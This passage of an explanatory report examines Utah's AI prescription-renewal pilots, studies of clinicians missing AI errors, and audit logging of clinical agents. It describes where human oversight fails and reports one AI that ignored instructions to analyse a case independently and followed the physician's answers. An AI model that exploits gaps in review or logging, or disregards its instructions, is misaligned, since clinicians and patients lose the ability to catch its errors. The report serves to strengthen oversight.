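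Doctronic's process is the best documented. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed in October 2025, despite its title. Under the agreement, a patient proves her identity and photographs her old label or pill bottle. The AI looks up her dispensing history through Surescripts, a prescription network, and escalates if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and any monitoring tests that are due.

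The AI must escalate a case to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts or the patient may have a complication from the medicine. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives the renewal.

This arrangement has one gap when the AI can't match the patient's name or read the label. It tells her that it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. Refusing is sensible protection against fraud, but the AI doesn't escalate the case, so no clinician learns that she may be about to run out of medicine.

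The invented patient could use this service if she lived in Utah, because citalopram is on Doctronic's list. If she mentioned the fainting or the methadone, the agreement's rules should send her to a physician. If she mentioned neither, Surescripts would probably show only the citalopram, as the pharmacy's history does, so neither would trigger a referral. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

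Utah considered requiring access to patients' full health records, which often include test results and visit notes that a dispensing history lacks. The May memo recommended encouraging access rather than requiring it. A requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since roughly a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memo also points out that clinicians in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests.

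The point about access is fair, but the memo's claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring is hard to accept. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that needs blood tests, and the memo itself proposes requiring a blood test for another listed drug, the diuretic chlorthalidone.

### Who signs, and who gains from fewer escalations

Every prescription in these pilots is issued under the name and license of a human physician, the "prescriber of record". According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this ensures that a practitioner is accountable for every order. Doctronic's agreement weakens that claim, because the state promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients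 can still sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, but the physician has less reason to worry about her license.

The FAQ also requires companies to treat escalation as the tool working correctly, and says the agreements are written "so that a company gains nothing by escalating less". This is a good principle, because a company that profits from fewer escalations will be tempted to weaken the triggers for escalation.

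The FAQ doesn't explain how the agreements achieve this. A Doctronic renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic. The state says patients can have a free telehealth consultation with a physician, and an escalation leads to one. If Doctronic pays for that physician's time, it has a financial incentive to avoid escalations. A regulator could reduce that incentive by paying for escalated visits separately, or guard against it by requiring its approval for any change to the escalation triggers.

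### The three phases

In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which is much weaker than the review in the signed agreement.

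The agreement originally let Doctronic leave the first phase after 250 patients in total. The state has since changed this to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and it must still approve each move. It also removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the painkiller butalbital from the list.

The new threshold is better, since 250 blood pressure renewals reveal little about antidepressants. It is still a small number. If nobody finds a serious error in $n$ independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about

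$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 250 cases, that is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals. The drug groups are also broad. If they follow the classes in Doctronic's agreement, citalopram is grouped with at least 19 other drugs for mental and brain health, including melatonin and migraine treatments. If the 250 prescriptions were spread evenly across those drugs, about a dozen would be for citalopram.

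### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 Utah published a datasheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when a patient needed new lab work. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

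The datasheet gives no case counts, but its percentages translate into these approximate figures:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated | 280 |
| Physician found the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Physician found it overcautious | 87 |

The last two rows assume one physician review per escalated case, because the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives the 31% as a share of cases but the 69% as a share of "physician reviews". Fierce Healthcare instead describes the 69% as a share of physicians.

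Doctronic publicizes the 97% figure, but the way it was calculated favors the AI. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 cases the first had accepted and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

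The choice of agreement figure could affect which pilots advance. Utah requires at least 95% agreement before pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla Health's, can move beyond advance review. By that standard, Doctronic would fail if only agreement with the first physician counted, but pass if agreement with either physician were enough.

Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean a renewal was dangerous, since the physicians asked for more information and did not declare it unsafe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note written after about three months, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses had rated the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. However, a physician had authorized every renewal, so the lack of serious incidents reflects the AI and the physicians together and can't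 show how the AI would perform alone.

The 87 overcautious escalations seem acceptable at this stage. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Loosening the triggers might remove some of the 87, but it could also remove some of the 193. The five-month data aren't enough to estimate how many of each would be lost.

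### What the reviews couldn't show

Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, and the company needed high agreement to reach the next phase. The physicians may have been honest, but they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's methadone use, a physician who read the AI's summary would agree with the renewal, and that agreement would count as evidence that the AI was right.

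Later figures raise further doubts. Nonalgorithmic, citing reporting by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, says that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September and that its AI completed fewer than 600. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of all the requests, the number would have been about 1,670. Nonalgorithmic doesn't explain the gap, but perhaps many patients gave up or failed the identity check before the AI reached a recommendation, in which case the 72% describes only the patients who got that far.

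In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. A reliable rate can't be calculated without the total number of reviewed renewals.

The evidence before the launch was weaker still, because it came from diagnosing new complaints, which is a different task from checking whether a long-term medicine is still suitable. Doctronic had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and the top diagnosis matched in 81% of them and the treatment plan in 99.2%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), those results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely.

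In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun such an evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, lists outside validation of the reported data among the improvements. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are doing the review. The slides also claim that physicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. That would be strong evidence if pairs of physicians had independently assessed the same cases, but the slides don't describe the method.

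### The medical board's objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Their main medical argument was that a renewal is a fresh assessment, in which a clinician adjusts doses, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the medicine still works. Without that assessment, they argued, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

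The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because medical specialists had reviewed it before launch and a physician was checking every renewal. It also said the AI's questions and escalation rules covered the assessment the board wanted, and invited the board to help review the data.

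The reply is convincing about the first phase, in which a physician can still stop any renewal. It doesn't settle the board's objection to the later phases, when a patient may have the tablets before anyone reviews the case. The board's argument also has a weakness, because not every patient gets the careful reassessment it describes when a busy clinician approves a queue of renewals. It would be useful to compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones for similar patients, but the pilot's published figures don't include that comparison.

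In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, sided with the board and urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### After October 2026

Doctronic's AI for renewing prescriptions in Utah was still in its first phase in mid-October. The state had not approved a move to the second phase for any group of medicines, so a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal request.

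The agreement was due to end on October 24, 2026, unless the state extended it. Nonalgorithmic described the service as available on November 19, which suggests that the state did. But Nonalgorithmic didn't mention an extension, and the state's published list from mid-October didn't show one.

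## How well human review of an agent's work performs

In the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, a practitioner must authorize every renewal. This requirement protects patients only if the practitioner can spot an error and takes the time to look for one. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on teaching trainee doctors to use AI documentation tools, argues that the published evidence on AI-drafted notes addresses neither condition. Experiments on diagnosis and patient messages give a better idea of how many errors reviewers catch.

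### Before, afterwards or by sample

Doctronic's three phases correspond to the main forms of review: approval before an action, review afterwards and checking only a sample. Only approval beforehand can stop a dangerous citalopram prescription from reaching the pharmacy, but the patient has to wait until a physician is free. With review afterwards, she could collect her tablets on Friday evening and the physician would look at the case on Monday. That is soon enough to correct a wrong quantity, but not to prevent a heart rhythm problem on Saturday.

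Some services review an agent's work almost as it happens. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chat agent from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. This catches errors early, but a doctor must be available whenever patients are chatting.

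Sampling mainly measures how often the agent goes wrong. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. A sample of that size reveals common errors quickly but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose one prescription renewal in 2,000 involves a dangerous drug missing from the chart. A clinic with 20,000 renewals would have about ten such cases, and a random 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would still have to notice that the drug was missing.

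### How many errors remain

If an agent errs in a share $e$ of cases, and reviewers catch and correct a share $d$ of those errors, the share of cases that still contain an error is

$$e(1-d)$$

A better agent lowers $e$, but it can also lower $d$, because people who rarely find a mistake stop looking hard for one. These invented figures are for 1,000 renewals:

| | Older agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
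| Errors by the agent | 50 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 8 |
| Errors that reach patients | 10 | 12 |

The better agent makes 60% fewer errors, but slightly more errors reach patients. A clinic that tracks only the agent's accuracy would miss this increase and consider the upgrade a success. To keep the number of errors reaching patients at 10 or below, reviewers would have to catch at least half of the better agent's errors.

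Both $e$ and $d$ depend on how an error is defined. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI reviewers to look for errors in notes from three AI documentation tools already in use. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. Changing only the reviewers' instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

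### Google's g-AMIE study

Vedadi and colleagues' own system, g-AMIE, provides the most detailed look at physicians reviewing an agent's work. Google published the study in July 2025. The system keeps the interview separate from the medical decision:

1. One agent interviews the patient by text. It starts with broad questions, then asks narrower ones to test possible diagnoses.
2. A second agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and removes any individualized medical advice, which means a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient.
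3. A third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan.
4. A physician later reads the note, the draft and the transcript, and edits whatever needs editing. She then either authorizes the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold individualized advice and write a note and a draft message. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

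| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that definitely contained individualized advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Questions about warning signs that the interviewer covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Favorable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

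A language model scored the leading diagnoses against the known answers, and people rated the rest. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Reviewers preferred working with g-AMIE's cases over the physicians' cases, but said in interviews that editing was mentally demanding.

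The figures for definite advice make g-AMIE look slightly better than it does on a stricter measure, by which it kept to the rule in 90.0% of interviews, against 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the physicians. A single rater judged each interview, and the line between advice and ordinary intake is unclear. While developing the system, Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations, and the three agreed only 80% of the time. In one borderline case from the main study, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. That comment is tailored to the patient, but many people would call it ordinary intake.

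The checking agent's accuracy, about 96%, has the same weakness. Vedadi and colleagues measured it against the average labels of the two students who agreed most, which removed much of the disagreement. A worried patient could easily take the renewal agent's question "Have you had a heart tracing this year?" as advice to get one. A clinic that tells its agent not to give medical advice should therefore write down examples and have several clinicians label them before it relies on the rule.

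Physicians' edits did not clearly improve g-AMIE's work. They improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in the other 43. Edits improved human interviewers' diagnoses more often, in 20% of scenarios with physician interviewers and 17% with the other interviewers, but those diagnoses were worse to begin with and had more room to improve. The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and their edits tended to improve its follow-up recommendations.

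Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons why the edits helped so little. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they may have imagined a different clinical setting from the one the raters had in mind. They also had only two options, although some wanted to phone the patient or order a test.

The study used actors, text chat and 60 constructed scenarios with known answers, which don't represent a real clinic. The workflow suited an AI system and was unfamiliar to the human interviewers, so Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. Nobody planted errors in g-AMIE's notes, so the study doesn't measure what share of serious errors a reviewer would catch.

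### How often clinicians accept wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of this tendency in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

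The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

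Drafted messages are closer to what a renewal agent produces. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. One draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and five physicians flagged it. Only one physician caught all four errors, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

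The researchers suspected that the 14 sound drafts had made the physicians less watchful. An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, deliberately built up radiologists' trust in an AI by making its suggestions right for the first 10 images. Its suggestions were then wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

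Other studies found much less harm. In a crossover trial with eight pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that AI help turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 477 of 5,264 observations and reduced accuracy in only 32. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, or about 2%, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. By contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that wrong AI advice overturned 38 correct judgments across 560 assessments, while correct advice fixed 29 wrong ones.

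Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on 1,570 real drafts. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded, so clinicians seem to reject many of the bad ones. But a few subtle omissions were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

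Reviewers probably do best with errors that are visible on the page, such as garbled words. *For the record*, a review of voice documentation tools, cites work in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A missing drug, the kind of error the citalopram draft would have, is harder to notice because nothing on the page points to it.

### Approvals in seconds

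These experiments all assume that the reviewer reads the case, but some reviewers sign off too quickly to have read it. The best-known example comes from insurance. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged treatments that didn't match the insurer's list for a diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

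Cigna replied that the process covered routine, low-cost items and took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. That is a reasonable defense of using software to sort simple claims, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added, since nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The software was much simpler than an AI agent, but agents will make it easier to produce large batches of plausible decisions that need only a signature. Xie and colleagues warn that human oversight of such systems can become procedural rather than substantive.

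A rule like California's, which requires a professional to consider the patient's own history, makes it harder to defend signing a draft without reading it. A clinic can look for such sign-offs by comparing the time between opening and signing a draft with the time needed to read it. This check only catches the worst cases, because a physician can leave a draft open for two minutes while she answers the phone.

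### Showing the reviewer more

An obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the agent's sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change the original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

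The sources made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These groups are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the experiment can't prove that the citations caused the difference.

The citalopram draft could mislead a physician if it included the line "no interacting medicines" with a link to the medication list. The list really does contain none, but the conclusion would still be wrong. A link to what the agent didn't or couldn't check would be more useful here than another link to what it did. Explanations can similarly increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

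Warnings about specific cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training again saw six cases, three of them with errors in the AI's recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The two cues were tested only together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light probably mattered more, because physicians can't use a general accuracy figure to identify which recommendation to doubt.

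### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each independently miss 65% of errors, only 42% of errors get past both. Radiologists have long used double reading, which Vedadi and colleagues note improves accuracy but takes much more work. But reviewers of an agent's draft are rarely independent, since they usually read the same summary. A second reviewer therefore adds most by looking at the original records or talking to the patient.

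A second AI is cheaper than a human reviewer, but it also tends to miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking clinical notes were much worse at noticing omissions than at noticing errors in what the notes contained. Giving the model more votes, rewording its prompt and several other changes did not make its detection of omissions from a single note usable. In the planted-error study of patient messages, which the paper cites, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors.

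The traffic light would probably be green for the citalopram renewal too, because its three models would all read the same incomplete chart.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

Another proposal is to have physicians form their own judgment before seeing the agent's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. The evidence for this is weak. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomized 70 US physicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who saw it second, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

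That trial is a poor test of catching errors because nobody put deliberate mistakes into the AI's advice, and early influence from a good adviser is mostly helpful. In the second group, the AI's analysis was also not fully independent, because the AI received the physician's answers along with the case and seemed to follow them despite instructions to analyze the case first. A clinic that wants two separate opinions should therefore withhold the physician's answer from the model until it has finished its analysis.

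*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested whether physicians noticed when an AI system was malfunctioning. Requiring them to make an independent assessment first did not improve their oversight. The paper suggests that the requirement might still help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it would take extra time. It also argues that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once.

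### Planted errors and lighter workloads

There are reasons to expect planted errors and workload limits to improve human review, but no clinical trial seems to have tested either. Airport security already projects images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, and a clinic could similarly add invented renewals containing known errors to the physician's queue. If she caught 40 of 50, her catch rate for that kind of error would be about 80%. The planted cases would also make errors more common in her queue, which might keep her watchful.

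Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble the agent's real errors, including omissions, or the clinic will measure the wrong skill. The software must withdraw a planted draft as soon as someone signs it. Reviewing planted cases takes time away from real ones, so a clinic with long queues can use only a few.

Limiting reviewers' workload could plausibly improve their checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. But *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists accepted wrong advice at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Limiting the review queue might therefore reduce the harm from each error more than the number of errors.

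Clinics can also remove unnecessary review work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response. Even the drafts that are used may not save time, because errors and unnecessary details can leave physicians with more editing, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, German clinicians expected agents to redistribute work rather than remove it.

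### When review makes the result worse

The formula $e(1-d)$ leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change a share $f$ of the agent's correct outputs, review reduces the total number of errors only when

$$ed > (1-e)f$$

With the better agent in the invented example, review removes 8 errors per 1,000 renewals. If physicians wrongly change more than 8 of the 980 correct drafts, patients would get more accurate renewals without review. This becomes more likely as agents improve, because physicians have fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts that they could wrongly change.

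Some evidence already points that way. In a trial of 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was slightly but not significantly higher than either group of physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial on treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it, but not necessarily better than GPT-4 alone. The edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses also did more harm than good. Models have improved a great deal since these trials, so the gap may now be wider.

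This is a strong argument against having physicians rewrite everything an agent produces, but a weaker one against review itself, because every error counts equally toward accuracy. If physicians prevent one fatal prescription but needlessly delay ten harmless renewals, accuracy falls. Most people would still accept that trade, as long as no delayed patient runs out of medicine.

These trials also gave the model and the physicians the same written case, with the relevant facts in it, so they can't measure the rare failures caused by a gap in the record. The covering physician might be worse than the agent at working through a textbook case but still be the only one who can open the methadone letter.

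Accountability is still a separate reason to keep a reviewer, and the German clinicians expected to delegate actions to agents while remaining responsible for them. But signing off on a decision doesn't by itself enable a reviewer to explain it, and it is unfair to hold a physician responsible for an error she had neither the information nor the time to find.

When an agent does a task well, a physician's time is probably better spent checking a few things that the agent is likely to get wrong or can't see. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes fixed checks of critical details, such as medicines, doses and allergies in notes, and warning symptoms in patients' messages, but acknowledges that nobody has shown that these checks reduce harm. For the citalopram renewal, the covering physician could leave the draft's wording alone and spend her time reading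 the old ECG and the addiction clinic's letter, and calling the patient to ask what else she takes.

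## Recording what an agent did and on whose authority

Suppose the patient in the invented case reaches an emergency department on Saturday with a dangerous heart rhythm, a day after asking for her citalopram. The clinic has to work out what its agent read, whether the agent escalated the case in time, and who was responsible for the case by then. Its main evidence is the audit trail, which records who or what accessed data or acted, when, for what purpose and on whose authority.

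### What an investigator needs to find out

The audit trail should let an investigator answer six questions:

- Which records did the agent read, including any that left no trace in its answer?
- What did it change or send, and what did it try to do?
- Which task was it working on?
- Under whose authority was it acting?
- Which versions of the model, its instructions and the clinic's rules were running?
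- Who approved the result, and what exactly did that person see?

An investigator can partly answer the first two questions from an ordinary EHR access log, which typically lists a user, a patient, the record opened and the time. That is a decent start when the user is a physician, because the investigator can ask her about the rest.

The EHR's log misses some kinds of agent activity entirely. It has no entry for a request that the gate refuses, because the request never reaches the EHR. It also doesn't record the pharmacy search or anything the agent sends to the vendor's model, because those go to other systems. What the agent sends to the model may be the largest disclosure. Even if the agent has its own identity, the log usually has no field for its task or model version. The EHR records who signed a prescription, but not necessarily what the draft looked like when the signer opened it.

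### Three entries for the citalopram request

FHIR's record type for such events is AuditEvent. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, from the draft of FHIR's sixth release, says it holds the who, what, where, when and why of an event. Confusingly, it calls every participant an "agent", human or not.

Suppose the covering physician opens the renewal request at 3:10 p.m. on Friday, which starts the AI agent on her behalf, and then sees another patient. The woman mentions her fainting only in a second message, at 3:14. Three of the resulting entries would have these fields in common:

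- `patient` identifies the woman whose data the agent used.
- `basedOn` points to her renewal request, which is the task.
- `authorization` gives the purpose, in this case treatment.
- `agent` appears twice, once for the AI agent and once for the covering physician.
- `source` identifies the system that reported the event, which is the gateway between the agent and the EHR.

The other main fields differ:

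| Field | Potassium search | Search for letters | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `occurred` | 3:11:05 p.m. | 3:11:20 p.m. | 3:14:30 p.m. |
| `subtype` | Search | Search | The clinic's own code for an escalation |
| `outcome` | Success | Success, with the decision "denied" | Success, with the note delivered |
| `agent.policy` | Renewal rules, version 12 | Renewal rules, version 12 | Symptom rules, version 4 |
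| `entity` | The query and the result from the spring | The query only | The second message and the handover note |

When the physician accepts the case at 3:26, the gateway adds a fourth entry under her name. If she later approves a prescription, the entry for that approval should include the digest of the exact draft she approved.

In *StructureDefinition FASTConsentAuditEvent*, a FHIR specification for recording consent checks, "success" means only that the software completed the check without an error. The log can therefore show "success" for a search that the software refused. An investigator who filtered the log for failures would miss every refusal, so the clinic should record separately whether the software released the data.

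HL7 suggests that the entry for a search contain the query, but the query doesn't identify the records the agent read. If the clinic repeats the potassium search on Monday, it may get a result that arrived over the weekend. The gateway should therefore also list each record the search returned, with its version number.

### What AuditEvent and Provenance leave out

Only newer versions of FHIR make the task easy to record. In Release 4, which most US systems still use, AuditEvent has no `basedOn` or `patient` element, so a clinic needs an extension to link an audit entry to the renewal request.

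AuditEvent also has no dedicated field for who delegated to whom. It can list the physician, the renewal agent and a pharmacy agent, but the clinic has to use role codes to show that authority passed in that order. The entry can point to a description of the AI agent that includes the agent's version, but the version of the agent's instructions has to go in a general-purpose list of names and values, where each vendor may choose different names.

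FHIR's other relevant record type, Provenance, documents how a piece of data reached its current state. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* adapts it for AI. For the handover note, the Provenance record could identify the AI system as author and the physician as verifier, and list the prompt and the clinical records the system received.

The guide makes Provenance optional but requires a label, `AIAST`, on every record that AI produced or changed. An earlier version let developers choose either one. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) summarizes a discussion in which the standards architect John Moehrke argued for always requiring the label, because without it, software would have to keep searching for Provenance records. Malte Sussdorff, a developer, reported that his implementation already worked in two German practices with about ten doctors. A doctor there approves the AI's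 suggestions before the software saves them with Provenance attached.

The guide's main gap for agents is that it covers data that AI produced or changed, but not data that AI only read. If the renewal agent read the methadone letter and wrote nothing, it would leave neither a label nor a Provenance record. HL7 also relies on the system that produces the data to report AI involvement accurately, and the label doesn't show whether a clinician checked the data.

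The guide doesn't yet explain how to record several AI systems working in sequence. In Health Samurai's example, AI fills out a questionnaire through a phone call, and the transcription, extraction and form-filling steps would each need a separate Provenance record. Sussdorff's team already does something similar by saving the transcript as a separate record. The clinic could do the same with the form its reading model fills in from the patient's message.

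Researchers have proposed ways to fill other gaps:

- **Links between AI use and care.** *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a log of each use of a medical AI model, with fields for the model, the user, the inputs and the outputs. Its entries can link to AuditEvent and other FHIR records.
- **Rules and rejected options.** *ClinGuard* (2026) has fields for the version of each rule that applied and for the reasons the system rejected alternatives.
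- **A description of the agent.** *AGENT-O* (2026) proposes a machine-readable card for each healthcare agent, which is meant to work alongside HL7's guide.

*ClinGuard*'s fields would help most in the citalopram case because they would show which version of the letter rule was in force when the gate blocked the search. None of the three is part of the FHIR standard, so a hospital that wants these fields has to write them into its vendor contract.

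### Linking entries in a hash chain

An audit trail is weak evidence if someone can quietly edit it. A hash function turns a text into a fingerprint, like the digest of a draft prescription. In a hash chain, each entry stores a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $h_i$ is its fingerprint, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two pieces of text.

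A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which is too long to work by hand. A toy version can turn each entry into a number, add seven times the previous fingerprint, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from zero, and the entry numbers are invented:

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium search | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Refused search for letters | 735 | 7 × 412 + 735 = 3,619 | 619 |
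| Escalation | 268 | 7 × 619 + 268 = 4,601 | 601 |

Suppose someone changes "denied" to "allowed" in the second entry, and its number becomes 731. The calculation now gives 615, which doesn't match the stored 619. If they replace 619 with 615, the third entry's fingerprint should be 573, but the stored one is 601. Hiding the change therefore requires recalculating every later fingerprint.

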